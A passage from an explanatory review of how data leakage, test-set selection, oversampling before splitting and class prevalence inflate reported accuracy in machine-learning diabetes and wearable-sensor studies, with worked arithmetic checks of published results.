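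Five-fold cross-validation trains five models, each on 80% of the data. The average score estimates how well the training method works with that much data, not how well any one finished model works. Repeated cross-validation divides the data into new folds several times and averages the results, so the score depends less on any one division. The spread between repetitions shows how much the score depends on the division, but not how much it would change if the researchers recruited different people.

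Cross-validation folds are not separate experiments, because their training sets overlap, but researchers often calculate confidence intervals from the spread between folds as if they were. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, checked such intervals on about 1,800 public datasets, using a held-out half of each dataset to measure the AUC independently. The nominal 95% intervals contained the independent value only 55% of the time. Even a perfect 95% interval would contain it only about 83% of the time, because the independent value is itself an estimate.

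Overlap can also make a small lead look certain. Baygin and colleagues imagine an algorithm that beats another by an average of 2.5 points over 50 folds. A standard test, which treats the 50 differences as independent, puts the probability of such a lead arising by chance at about one in 18,000. Correcting for the overlap raises it to about one in 11.

Nested cross-validation deals with a different problem, which arises when researchers use the same folds both to choose a model and to report its score. An outer loop sets one fold aside, and an inner loop runs cross-validation on the remaining data to choose the features, settings and algorithm. The researchers retrain the chosen version on all the remaining data, test it once on the fold they set aside, and repeat this for every outer fold. Different outer folds may lead to different choices, so the result estimates how well the entire procedure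 works, including the choosing. The method also takes a lot of computation. With ten outer folds, five inner folds and 20 candidates, the researchers must train 1,010 models.

Nested cross-validation can give considerably lower scores than ordinary cross-validation, even when the data are split by person. *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning* (2025) compared the two methods on recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Across several random seeds, one network's median score was about 5 to 8 points lower with nesting. Nesting can leave less data for training, which may explain some of the drop.

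### Reporting the best of many results

Suppose 50 models all have a true accuracy of 86%, and a researcher tests each on 200 people. Some will score above 86% by luck and others below. If their errors are independent, the best of the 50 will score 91.2% on average, according to Baygin and colleagues. Even if every test is done properly, the highest score will probably overstate how well its model would do on new people. Real candidate models tend to make similar mistakes, so the gap between the best score and the true accuracy is usually smaller.

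The effect grows as the test set shrinks. If 20 models guess at random for each of 22 people, the best will be right about 70% of the time on average.

Using real tabular data, Roth picked the best of ten models on the test set and compared its AUC with that of a model picked at random. The best of ten scored 0.083 higher on average with 100 rows of data and 0.039 higher with 10,000. Part of this gain is real, since some models are better than others, and that part remains however large the dataset. Reporting the best of five random seeds also raised a random forest's AUC by 0.012, and the best of 100 raised it by 0.026. Logistic regression gained nothing because its training isn't random.

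In sensor studies, the number of candidate models grows quickly. Four sensors can be combined in 15 ways, and trying five window lengths for each combination gives 75 candidates, even with a single algorithm. Site and colleagues compared sensor combinations and searched for the best window length before arriving at their score of 98.2%. If they made those choices on the same records that produced the score, it is partly a result of picking the highest of many scores. They could have avoided this by making the choices within the training data and using the test set only once, at the end.

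### When shuffling is harmless

A random split already puts records in random order, so shuffling them first only produces a different random split and doesn't change the score on average. *An Effective Methodology for Diabetes Prediction in the Case of Class Imbalance* (2025) nevertheless recommends shuffling the Pima records before splitting them, on the grounds that this can improve the metrics.

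The paper could not have shown a benefit from shuffling, because all five of its procedures include it. Three of them reach accuracies of about 84% to 85%, and the other two reach 90.5% and 95.5%. Those two also duplicate records of women with diabetes before the split, which can put copies of the same record in both the training and test sets. This duplication is a much more likely reason than shuffling for their higher accuracy.

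The lower figures are puzzling too. The 85.06% figure matches 131 correct answers out of 154, the size of a single fold, but no whole number out of 768. The other four accuracies also match whole numbers in single folds, so the paper seems to report only one fold for each procedure. It also uses a different seed to draw the folds each time, and sometimes four folds and sometimes five, without explaining why. This does not prove that anyone chose the seeds by their scores, but a reader cannot rule it out. If a model classifies 77% of the 768 women correctly, picking the best of 50 random test sets of 154 would raise its score to about 84%.

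Shuffling the data is harmless, and often necessary, when the file is in a meaningful order. If all the people with diabetes come first, an unshuffled fold may contain only people with diabetes. Shuffling becomes misleading when researchers try several shuffles and keep the one with the best score. To avoid this, they can fix one seed before seeing any results, or use many seeds and report the average and the spread. In wearable studies, they should shuffle by person rather than by window.

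### SweetDeep and its 285 participants

*SweetDeep*, published in December 2025, reports its results both by recording and by person. The researchers recruited 438 people, mainly through hospitals in France and Algeria, and classified them by blood test. They left out the 153 with prediabetes, which made the task easier, and kept 123 people with type 2 diabetes and 162 without diabetes. Participants wore a Samsung Galaxy Watch 7 at home for six days and made two-minute recordings before and after meals, about 20 per person. The watch supplied an ECG, pulse-based estimates related to blood pressure, and estimates of body composition from a weak electric current. A small neural network took these measurements, the time of day, and the person's age and any family history of diabetes as inputs.

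The researchers divided the participants into three folds of 95, keeping each person's recordings in the same fold. They classified each person by averaging the probabilities from that person's recordings.

| | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single recordings | 80.9% | 77.5% | 82.9% |
| People | 82.5% | 79.7% | 84.6% |

The model correctly classified 235 of the 285 people, or 82.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 87%. Always answering "no diabetes" would be correct for 162 people, or 57%. Treating the roughly 5,700 recordings as independent would give a margin of one percentage point either way, understating the uncertainty by a factor of more than four.

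That uncertainty affects the paper's conclusions about its sensors. The researchers removed one group of inputs at a time and retrained the model. Accuracy fell each time, and they concluded that every group contributes meaningfully. But each person in the test set accounts for 0.35 percentage points of accuracy. The model classified six fewer people correctly without the ECG and four fewer without the blood-pressure estimates, differences that could easily come from chance. It classified 20 fewer correctly without age, which is much stronger evidence that age matters. The published design also had the highest accuracy of the 15 versions compared. The researchers say they did no additional tuning of the settings, but if the comparison influenced the design, the 82.5% is slightly too high.

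Most of the participants with diabetes were already taking medication for it. Only 24 learned of their diabetes through the study, and they are the group most like the people a screening programme is meant to find. If the model detected diabetes in 19 of those 24, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity in this group would run from 58% to 93%.

The researchers also let the model abstain by answering "don't know" for anyone whose estimated probability of diabetes was between 42% and 58%. It abstained on 27 people (9.5%), and accuracy rose to 84.5%, measured on the other 258. By subtraction, the model had been right about 17 of the 27 and wrong about 10, so these were harder cases. The researchers state that abstention makes the model no more capable. With abstention, 218 of the 285 participants received a correct answer, down from 235, and 27 needed a blood test to get any answer.

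This may be a good trade for a screening device, since a blood test is more reliable than an uncertain prediction. But a model can raise its accuracy by declining more people, so its accuracy is hard to interpret without the share it declined. The researchers chose the 42–58% band on the same folds they used to report the result. This probably introduced little bias, because they chose the band to keep abstentions below 10%, not to maximise accuracy. However, new participants might fall inside the band more or less often.

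### Prediabetes in 22 people

*Prediabetes detection in unconstrained conditions using wearable sensors* reports a higher accuracy, 0.86, from a much smaller group. Ten participants with prediabetes and twelve with normal glucose wore a CGM and a smartwatch for two weeks and recorded their meals. The researchers tested the model on each person after training it on the other 21. An accuracy of 0.86 means the model classified 19 of the 22 people correctly, with an exact interval of about 65% to 97%. The higher accuracy is therefore no evidence that this method works better than SweetDeep. The different task and the use of a glucose sensor also make the two results hard to compare.

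The researchers tested three sets of sensor features on the same 22 people and got accuracies of 0.65, 0.73 and 0.86. They highlight the 0.86 result, which classified only three more people correctly than the 0.73 result. They reasonably call the work a proof of concept, describe the dataset as small and biased, and ask for a larger and more diverse study.

The paper also compares its sensitivity of 0.92 with 0.80 for a pair of standard blood tests, and concludes that the method can serve as an effective screening tool. Among ten people with prediabetes, that difference is about one person. A single round of testing on ten people could give a sensitivity of 0.9 or 1.0, but not 0.92. The researchers averaged 20 rounds, which might explain the figure, but the paper reports the same 0.92 for a fixed rule based on a different pair of blood tests, and a fixed rule would give the same result every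 time. The two groups may have been swapped in the calculation, since 11 out of 12 is 0.92.

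## Preparing the data before splitting it

Before training a model, researchers usually fill in missing values, put features on a common scale and drop features that look useless, and they often add artificial records of the rarer class. Preprocessing leakage occurs when one of these steps uses the test records, as happens whenever researchers prepare the whole dataset before splitting it. The effect ranges from nothing measurable to making a model that guesses look almost perfect. The worst cases come from steps that use the labels or create new records.

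### Eight kinds of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 papers that documented errors in machine-learning research, affecting 294 studies across 17 fields. They consider this a lower bound, partly because most reviewers had read only the text of the studies, not the code. Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into eight kinds, listed here with examples from diabetes prediction.

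| Group | Kind of leakage | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test data not kept apart | No test set | Scoring a model on the records that trained it |
| | Joint preparation | Adding artificial records before the split |
| | Joint feature selection | Keeping the pulse features that best separate all participants |
| | Duplicates | The same patient's row in both sets |
| Illegitimate inputs | Inputs unavailable in real use | A metformin prescription |
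| Test data that do not match the claim | Leakage from the future | Estimating Monday's glucose from Tuesday's readings |
| | Dependent records | One person's windows in both sets |
| | Biased choice of test data | Leaving out people with prediabetes |

Preprocessing leakage means preparing the training and test data together or using both to select features. Kapoor and Narayanan describe these two errors but do not rank them by size, so the size of each effect has to come from other studies and from arithmetic.

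### Scaling and ordinary imputation

Scaling usually means subtracting a feature's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If researchers calculate these two numbers from all 768 women in the Pima table, the results depend partly on the 154 women in a 20% test set. This is leakage in the strict sense, but the amount is very small. The average for all 768 women typically differs from the average for the 614 training women by about 0.02 standard deviations, and the calculation does not use the labels.

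Roy (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy*, compared scaling before and after the split on 7,043 records of telephone customers, where the task is to predict who will cancel. Accuracy averaged 76.69% across ten algorithms in both cases. The order is more likely to matter in a wearable study with ten participants, because one unusual person can noticeably shift the average used for scaling.

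Imputation means filling in missing values. Filling each gap with the column's median is about as harmless as scaling, for the same reasons. More elaborate methods estimate each missing value from similar records or from the other columns. These also do little harm unless they use the diagnosis column, in which case the filled-in values can depend on the diagnosis the model is meant to predict.

### Filling gaps with class averages

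Some researchers fill in a record's missing values with the average for its class (diabetes or no diabetes), so the inputs contain information about the label the model is supposed to predict.

In the Pima table, insulin is missing for 374 women. Among the 394 women with a measurement, the average is 130.29 for those who did not develop diabetes and 206.85 for those who did. Class-average imputation therefore writes 130.29 into the records of 236 women and 206.85 into those of the other 138. Measured insulin values are all whole numbers, so these two values appear only in imputed records. A decision tree can learn that 130.29 means "no" and 206.85 means "yes", and so classify all 374 women correctly without using any medical information. If it is right about 77% of the others, its overall accuracy is (374 + 0.77 × 394) / 768, or 88%.

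Splitting the data first does not solve this. Even if researchers calculated both averages from the training women alone, they would still have to look up a test woman's outcome to decide which average to give her. A clinic could not do that for a new patient. Class-average imputation is therefore a form of target leakage, and the remedy is to use one value for everybody, calculated from the training data.

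### The "imputation paradox"

Imputation can also lower a score. Kishore and Navaneethan merged clinical records with a telephone survey that had no blood tests. They use the term "imputation paradox" for the AUC lost when researchers fill in the main diagnostic tests with a median for people who never had them. In their data, this gave 71.7% of the training records the same HbA1c value and the same glucose value. This is a loss of information, not leakage, since they report using only training data to compute the medians and scaling and to generate the artificial records.

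They attribute the whole 0.130 gap in AUC between their clinical and merged models to this loss, but another of their experiments casts doubt on that explanation. They built a system that sends patients with both blood tests, about 28% of the total, to the clinical model and everyone else to the merged model. Its AUC was 0.8496, only 0.0015 higher than the merged model's. If filling in medians had badly damaged the merged model, bypassing it for these patients should have helped more. Probably the merged model already made good use of blood tests where they existed, and the survey respondents were harder to classify without them. A model trained on the survey alone reached an AUC of 0.782.

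### Choosing features

Feature selection uses the labels, because researchers keep the features that best separate people with diabetes from people without it. Selecting features before splitting the data is more likely to inflate reported accuracy when there are many candidate features and few people.

Suppose a study records 1,000 yes-or-no features for 20 people, ten of whom have diabetes, and every value is as random as a coin toss. By chance, about six of the features will match the diagnosis for at least 16 of the 20 people. If the researchers pick one of these six using everyone's data and then cross-validate a model on it, the model will be right about 80% of the time or more. On new people it would be right half the time. Cross-validation cannot reveal this, because the researchers chose the feature using data from the people in each test fold. If they had instead chosen a feature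 again within each training set, the model would have scored about 50% on average.

Pima has only eight inputs, so selecting among them before the split can inflate accuracy only a little. The risk is much greater in sensor studies. The ECG device for type 1 diabetes, for instance, used 7,740 numbers for every five seconds of signal, from at most 29 people. Using that many inputs doesn't necessarily cause leakage, but choosing the best few of them before the split almost certainly would.

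### How SMOTE makes artificial records

When one class is much rarer than the other, many researchers add records to the rarer class, which is called oversampling. The best-known method is SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, published in 2002. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 34,000 works that cite it, half of them outside computer science.

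SMOTE takes a record x from the rarer class, finds its nearest neighbours within that class (normally five), picks one at random and places a new record somewhere on the straight line between the two:

new = x + λ(neighbour − x)

Here λ is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose x is a woman with a glucose of 150 and a BMI of 32, and her neighbour has a glucose of 170 and a BMI of 36. If λ is 0.25, the artificial woman has a glucose of 155 and a BMI of 33. She gets the label "diabetes" because both real women have it.

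An artificial record made by oversampling resembles two real ones and carries their label. This is harmless if all three are in the training set. But if the researchers oversample before splitting the data, similar records can end up in both the training and test sets, and a model that has memorized a training record will classify the similar test record correctly.

### SMOTE before the split in the Pima data

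The Pima table has 500 women who did not develop diabetes and 268 who did, so balancing the classes adds 232 artificial positive records and brings the total to 1,000. An 80:20 split that preserves the balance then puts 200 records in the test set, 100 of them positive. Because 232 of the 500 positive records are artificial, about 46 of the 100 positive test records do not describe real women.

Each of these 46 artificial women was made from two real women, each of whom has an 80% chance of being in the training set. The chance that at least one of the two is there is 1 − 0.2², or 96%. For nearly every artificial woman in the test set, then, the model was trained on at least one of the real women she was made from.

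Real records in the test set also leak into the training set. About 54 of the positive test records are real, and each is a parent of 1.4 artificial training records on average. With an 80:20 split, 36% (1 − 0.8²) of the artificial training records should have at least one parent in the test set. Roy counted such records in the telephone data, using the same split, and found 36.6%.

Half of the test set's records are also now positive, compared with 35% of the real women, so accuracy and positive predictive value measured on it no longer apply to the original group, even if the model has memorised nothing.

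### The correct order

To avoid all of this, researchers need to split first:

1. Divide the people into a training set and a test set.
2. Using the training set alone, calculate the medians for missing values and the averages and standard deviations for scaling, and choose the features.
3. Apply these stored values and choices to both sets.
4. Run SMOTE on the training set only.
5. Train the model, then score it on the real records in the test set.

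For Pima, the training set would contain 400 women who stayed free of diabetes and 214 who developed it. SMOTE would add 186 artificial records to the second group, and the test set would remain 154 real women, 54 of whom developed diabetes. In cross-validation, researchers have to repeat every step for each fold. Common software can do this automatically if they put the steps and the model into a pipeline.

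Splitting the data before applying SMOTE matters even more with wearable data. SMOTE creates an artificial window by interpolating between a real window and one of its nearest neighbours. The neighbour often comes from the same person, which makes the artificial window almost a copy. When the two real windows come from different people, the artificial window belongs to neither person. If one of those people is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the artificial window carries data from one set into the other wherever it is placed, so even a careful split by person fails if it comes after SMOTE.

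Some methods of correcting class imbalance don't create new records. Random undersampling discards part of the larger class, as the developers of the ECG device did with their healthy segments. Doing this before the split changes the class balance of the test set but doesn't put a record in one set and a record derived from it in the other. Class weighting makes errors on the rarer class count for more during training and leaves the records unchanged.

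### Near-perfect predictions of preterm birth

The most thorough demonstration concerns preterm birth. In *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data* (2020; journal version 2021), Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues examined 24 machine-learning studies of one public dataset. It holds recordings of the uterus's electrical activity from 300 pregnant women, 38 of whom gave birth before 37 weeks. They judged only three of the studies to have a sound method. Eleven appeared to have oversampled before splitting the data. The other ten had either tested on a selected subset of the recordings or cut recordings into segments without keeping each woman's segments together when splitting the data.

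They rebuilt the eleven studies, filling in missing details as favourably as they could, and ran each twice, once with oversampling before the split and once with it after. The table gives the AUCs for the six studies that had reported an AUC for all recordings. ADASYN is a variant of SMOTE that adds more records where the rarer class is hard to separate.

| Algorithm and oversampling method | Published | Rebuilt, oversampling first | Rebuilt, splitting first |
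|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, SMOTE | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| AdaBoost, SMOTE | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| Random forest, SMOTE | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| Support vector machine, ADASYN | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Neural network, SMOTE | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis, ADASYN | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.62 |

Across all eleven studies, the AUC was between 0.47 and 0.62 when the data were split before oversampling. Vandewiele and colleagues could come close to the published scores only by oversampling before the split. Rebuilding a study cannot prove how the original was done, but it is hard to think of another detail that would raise the AUC from near chance to 0.99.

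In their simplest experiment, they generated 10,000 records with five random features and labelled a random 10% of them positive, so the features had no real relation to the labels. When they applied SMOTE before splitting the data, a model reached an AUC of 0.95. The AUC was 0.48 when they applied SMOTE after the split and 0.49 without SMOTE.

Later papers have not always reported these findings accurately. Intharah and colleagues write that Vandewiele and colleagues found more than 20 studies whose scores collapsed after a correct split, but Vandewiele and colleagues rebuilt eleven. Kishore and Navaneethan cite an audit of medical papers for the claim that applying SMOTE or scaling before the split inflates the AUC by up to 0.05. The source appears to be Kapoor and Narayanan, but their survey covers 17 fields and their own re-analysis is of civil war prediction. The 0.05 figure cannot be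 a general upper limit, since several of the preterm-birth models lost more than 0.4.

### SMOTE and class weighting compared

Roy tested whether any correction for imbalance inflates the score when it comes before the split, using the data on telephone customers, 27% of whom cancelled. The experiment applied SMOTE and class weighting both before and after the split, with ten algorithms and 15 random splits. F1 here is for the customers who cancelled.

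| Order | Correction | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation before the split | SMOTE | 84.0% | 0.84 |
| Preparation before the split | Class weighting | 76.7% | 0.57 |
| Split first | SMOTE | 76.8% | 0.58 |
| Split first | Class weighting | 76.6% | 0.57 |

Only applying SMOTE before the split raised scores noticeably. Class weighting before the split did not, which makes sense because it adds no records that could leak. Roy's main figure, an inflation of 13.1 percentage points in F1, understates the effect of SMOTE because it averages the SMOTE and class-weighting results. For SMOTE alone, the inflation was 26 points overall and ranged from 15 for logistic regression to 30 for a neural network. Flexible models gained most, as they did in the hopping study when the same people appeared in training and test data.

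Oversampling before splitting also makes half of the test records positive, which raises F1 even without leakage. Memorising related records therefore accounts for only part of the 26 points. The averages for the correct order imply a sensitivity of about 60% and a specificity of about 83%. On a half-positive test set, a model with those rates would have an F1 of about 0.68 instead of 0.58, but its accuracy would fall to about 71%. The leaky accuracy of 84% is thus about 13 points too high, rather than the seven suggested by a direct comparison with 76.8%.

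### How common the mistake is

Intharah and colleagues checked 71 studies of resampling methods, nearly all of which propose a new method. In 34, the authors make clear that they resampled only the training data, and in 36 they do not say whether they did. In the remaining study, the reported number of artificial records implies that the authors oversampled the whole dataset before cross-validation. The 36 unclear studies may not have made this mistake, but readers cannot rule it out, even though specialists in resampling wrote them.

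People who only use SMOTE seem to do worse. Intharah and colleagues read 110 applications in full from a random sample. The researchers had resampled before splitting in 46, had resampled only the training data in 41, and did not say in 23. Weighted by period of publication, the estimated share of applications with this mistake is 37% (95% interval 26% to 48%). AI systems did most of the classification under written rules, and Intharah and colleagues checked samples of it. Medicine was the largest field in the wider sample, but the estimate is not specific to diabetes.

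### Pima results near 99% and near 78%

Published accuracies on the Pima table range from the low 70s to almost 99%, although the studies use data from the same women. Part of this variation comes from whether a study performed augmentation, meaning any step that adds artificial records, before or after splitting the data.

In *Predictive Modelling for Diabetes Mellitus with Respect to Basic Medical History*, Purta, Mishra and colleagues applied SMOTE and two variants to the training data after the split. Their three algorithms classified between 71% and 77% of the test women correctly. SMOTE raised the accuracy of a random forest from 72.1% to 76.6%, a difference of seven women, and lowered the accuracy of gradient boosting from 76.0% to 74.0%. They filled in missing values and scaled the data before splitting it, which is leakage by Kapoor and Narayanan's definition but evidently did not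 produce very high accuracy.

In the same study, the random forest scored 96.1% on the training data but 72.1% on the test women when the data were resampled with SMOTE-ENN, which runs SMOTE and then deletes records whose class differs from that of most of their neighbours. Without a separate test set, a researcher would have published the 96.1%. Purta and colleagues call the gap overfitting. That may not be the whole explanation, because without resampling the forest's training score was only 75.9%, and a random forest normally scores close to 100% on the records it learned from. The training scores therefore look like cross-validation scores from within the resampled training data. If so, closely related synthetic records appeared in both the training and validation parts of each fold, and the records hardest to classify had already been deleted.

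AbdulAbbas presents the work as a way to prevent leakage and reports best accuracies of about 78% and 80%. The abstract lists imputation, SMOTE and scaling, but AbdulAbbas does not state there whether SMOTE came after the split. The scores at least show no sign of large inflation. By contrast, *An Effective Methodology for Diabetes Prediction in the Case of Class Imbalance* duplicated positive records before the split and reached 95.5%.

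Nguyen, Gong and colleagues (2024) report the highest of these accuracies, 98.75%, in *SDAGS*. They generated artificial records with SMOTE and a diffusion model, and trained a stack of five tree-based algorithms. According to their text and diagram, they used both generators after splitting the data, and they state that each test fold had 154 women. If that description is accurate, there was no leakage from augmentation.

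The published percentages do not fit the description. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* sets out a general way to check this, by asking whether any whole numbers of correct answers could produce all the reported scores.<br>

For the stacked model, the following counts reproduce the accuracy, sensitivity, specificity, precision and F1 in each case.

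| Data | Correct with diabetes | Correct without diabetes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Pima table | 50 of 54 | 90 of 100 | 90.91% |
| With SMOTE | 94 of 100 | 89 of 100 | 91.50% |
| With SMOTE and the diffusion model | 196 of 197 | 199 of 203 | 98.75% |

The test set grows from 154 records to 200 and then to 400, which are a fifth of the 768 original records, of the 1,000 that SMOTE produces, and of the 2,000 that Nguyen and colleagues say they generated with the diffusion model. The sensitivity of 99.49% could not have come from the test set they describe. A sensitivity that high but below 100% requires at least 195 people with diabetes, and a fold has about 54. Averaging five folds would not give 99.49% either, because one error among all 268 women with diabetes gives about 99.6% and two give about 99.3%.

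The counts therefore show that the 98.75% comes from a test set containing artificial records, whatever order the researchers intended. This may have been an accident. They used PyCaret, a software library that by default sets aside part of the data it receives for testing, so giving it an augmented table would put artificial records in the test set.

Augmentation does not fully explain the high scores. On the original table, the stacked model already scored 90.91%, and the best single algorithm averaged 88.28% over five folds, about ten points more than the results of AbdulAbbas or Purta and colleagues. Nguyen and colleagues replaced missing values and outliers before splitting. Filling the insulin gaps with class averages would produce a score of about 88%, as calculated above, but they describe using the median of each feature, so there is no evidence in the paper that class averages explain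 the scores.

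## Class balance, prevalence and resampling

Even when no information leaks, a score can mislead if the share of people with diabetes in the test set differs from the share in the population that will use the model. Many researchers also change that share by balancing the classes, because a model trained on few cases often misses most of them. But balancing also alters the risks that the model predicts.

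### High accuracy without finding anyone

A rule that always answers "no diabetes" is right 65% of the time in the Pima table, 90% where one person in ten has diabetes, and 99% where one in a hundred has it. A model that finds many cases can therefore be less accurate than a rule that finds none, which is called the accuracy paradox. Intharah and colleagues cite the mammography data that motivated SMOTE, on which a decision tree reached an accuracy of about 97%, while always choosing the more common class gave 97.68%.

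Readers should therefore compare any accuracy with the share of the largest class. In *Beyond Binary Classification*, Mujahid and Penkova (2026) used health survey data to classify 15,356 American adults as normal, prediabetic or diabetic, with an accuracy of up to 72%. Since 60.2% of these adults were normal, the best accuracy was about 12 percentage points higher than always answering "normal" would give. It was well below published figures of 98%, but they had left HbA1c out of the inputs because it defined the labels. The overall accuracy also hides weak results for prediabetes. XGBoost, one of their best models, found 65% of the people with prediabetes, and only 49% of the people it classified as prediabetic had the condition.

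### A wristband study with a half-positive test set

Always answering "no" gives only 50% accuracy on a balanced test set, so the accuracy paradox disappears. But balancing also makes a positive result look far more reliable than it would be in a screening programme.

In 2023, Shi, Dhaliwal and colleagues tested whether a cheap wristband could detect high glucose from the pulse (*Assessing Elevated Blood Glucose Levels Through Blood Glucose Evaluation and Monitoring*). They recruited 500 people at a women's and children's hospital in Singapore, of whom 90% were women, with an average age of 39 across the whole group. Most had a finger-prick test and a pulse recording (PPG) both before and after a drink with 75 g of sugar. The best of seven algorithms used nine pulse features plus age, sex, BMI and family history of diabetes. It classified 84.7% of readings correctly, with a sensitivity of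 81.05%, a specificity of 88.35% and a positive predictive value of 87.51%.

The label was a glucose reading of 7.8 mmol/L or more, not a diagnosis of diabetes. Only eight of the 500 people had diabetes. Many of the high readings came after the drink, so anything else that changed between the two recordings could also have helped the model identify high readings.

The paper does not say how many of the tested readings were high, but the scores reveal it. If π is the share of high readings, then

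accuracy = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × specificity

and the reported figures give π = (88.35 − 84.7) / (88.35 − 81.05), or exactly 0.5. The scores for naive Bayes and k-nearest neighbours give the same answer. Yet 266 of the 483 people tested after the drink, or 55%, had a high reading, and including the readings from before it would presumably lower the share.

Shi and colleagues mention "data imbalance" and list imbalanced-learn, a library of resampling methods, among their software, but do not describe any balancing. They probably balanced the whole dataset before cross-validation, since balancing only the training folds would have left the test folds with their natural class proportions. If they did so by oversampling, leakage would have inflated the 84.7%.

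Balanced test sets are common. Intharah and colleagues found that 46 of the 110 applications they read in full reported scores from resampled test data. Gragnaniello and colleagues also obtained their reported 89.52% on data in which half the cases were diabetic.

### From sensitivity to positive predictive value

Suppose a wristband detected diabetes itself with the sensitivity and specificity that Shi and colleagues reported for high glucose. Bayes' formula gives the probability that a person it flags has diabetes:

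positive predictive value = sensitivity × π / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

Here π is the prevalence. The numerator is the share of the population that the device flags correctly, and the denominator is the total share it flags. The table applies the formula to 10,000 people at three prevalences.

| | 50% | 10% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with diabetes | 5,000 | 1,000 | 300 |
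| Correctly flagged | 4,053 | 811 | 243 |
| Missed | 947 | 189 | 57 |
| Falsely flagged | 583 | 1,049 | 1,130 |
| Correctly cleared | 4,417 | 7,951 | 8,570 |
| Positive predictive value | 87% | 44% | 18% |
| Accuracy | 84.7% | 87.6% | 88.1% |

The device is the same in all three columns, but its positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have diabetes, falls as prevalence falls. At 50% prevalence, about seven in eight flagged people have diabetes. At 3%, fewer than one in five do, because there are 32 times as many healthy people as people with diabetes, and even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. Accuracy rises slightly from left to right, even though the positive predictive value falls.

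The 3% column is the most realistic for screening, which looks for people who do not know they have diabetes. In American survey data from 2005 to 2018, 4.0% of adults without a previous diagnosis had an HbA1c in the diabetic range. At 3% prevalence and the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to be 97.5% for half of the flagged people to have diabetes.

A device with an 18% positive predictive value can still be useful. If the next step is a blood test, the programme would do five to six blood tests for each case it finds, compared with 33 if it tested everyone, but it would miss 57 of the 300 cases. The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the new population, which is often too optimistic.

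### What balanced accuracy, F1 and the two curves leave out

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The rule that predicts no diabetes for everyone scores 50% at any prevalence, so balanced accuracy avoids the accuracy paradox. But the wristband's balanced accuracy is 84.7% in all three columns of the table, so it does not show that most of the wristband's alarms are false at 3% prevalence.

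F1 combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, so false alarms lower it. For the wristband, it falls from 0.84 at 50% prevalence to 0.57 at 10% and 0.29 at 3%, so it is unsafe to compare F1 scores between datasets with different class balances. F1 also ignores the people whom the model correctly clears, so it depends on which class the researchers call positive. *CopulaSMOTE* (Aich, Murshed and colleagues, 2025) reports F1 scores of 0.96 to 0.99 on a hospital dataset from Iraq in which 844 of 947 people have diabetes. A model that called everyone diabetic would score 0.94. The inputs also include HbA1c, which makes the high scores even less surprising.

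The AUC does not depend on prevalence or on a cut-off, so it is useful for comparing how well models rank people. For the same reason, it cannot show how many alarms would be false or whether the predicted risks are correct. Halving every predicted risk, for example, would not change the AUC.

The precision-recall curve plots positive predictive value against sensitivity as the cut-off changes. It shows false alarms that the AUC hides, but the area under it has no fixed baseline, because a model that guesses gets an area about equal to the share of positive records. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for ten clinical datasets, two of which show how far the measures can diverge.

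| Task | Share positive | AUC | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding undiagnosed type 2 diabetes | 4.0% | 0.83 | 0.13 |
| Predicting survival of sepsis | 92.6% | 0.70 | 0.97 |

The sepsis model has a larger area under the precision-recall curve than the diabetes model but is worse at ranking patients. Its area is 0.97, but guessing would achieve 0.93 because nearly all patients survived. The diabetes model's area of 0.13 is about three times what guessing would achieve, though it still implies many false alarms for each case found. Neither curve measures whether the predicted risks match observed frequencies.

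### The case for balancing the training data

Most software flags a person when the predicted risk is at least 50%. If only one person in ten has diabetes, few people will have a risk that high, and a model that predicts realistic risks will miss most cases. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) shows the same problem in ovarian cancer. A model trained on data in which about 20% of tumours were malignant had a specificity of 96% but a sensitivity of only 31% at the 50% cut-off. In simulations with a condition that affected 1% of people, the typical model flagged nobody.

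Researchers often respond to such results by balancing the training data, commonly with SMOTE. Aich and colleagues argue that SMOTE may create medically implausible artificial patients because it interpolates between neighbours without modelling how risk factors vary together. They instead use a copula, a mathematical description of how variables depend on one another, separate from the values each one takes.

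CopulaSMOTE ranks each measurement among the people in the rarer class, fits a copula to the ranks and draws new combinations of ranks from it. It then replaces each rank with a value that a real person had at about that rank. An artificial patient might have one woman's glucose and another's BMI, paired in a way that fits the overall pattern. Aich and colleagues compared it with SMOTE, two SMOTE variants and a neural generator called a normalizing flow. They used five algorithms and three datasets, and resampled only the training half of each split.

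SMOTE and CopulaSMOTE differed most clearly on data from a US telephone survey of 253,680 people, 13.9% of whom said they had diabetes. With gradient boosting, sensitivity was 45% after SMOTE and 77% after CopulaSMOTE. That is a large gain for a screening test, where a missed case may go untreated for years.

The AUC was 0.822 after SMOTE and 0.825 after CopulaSMOTE, so the two models ranked people almost equally well. The CopulaSMOTE model found more cases mainly because it flagged more people. Calculated from the published sensitivity and F1, positive predictive value fell from about 43% with SMOTE to 31% with CopulaSMOTE. Per 10,000 respondents, the CopulaSMOTE model found roughly 450 more people with diabetes and wrongly flagged roughly 1,500 more people without it.

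Other results from the same survey fit this explanation. With XGBoost, CopulaSMOTE raised F1 from 0.29 to 0.44 while the AUC fell from 0.824 to 0.809. With gradient boosting, the normalizing flow had the highest AUC of the five methods and the lowest F1. On Pima, only one of 60 comparisons between CopulaSMOTE and the other methods was statistically significant (p = 0.049). About three would be expected by chance alone.

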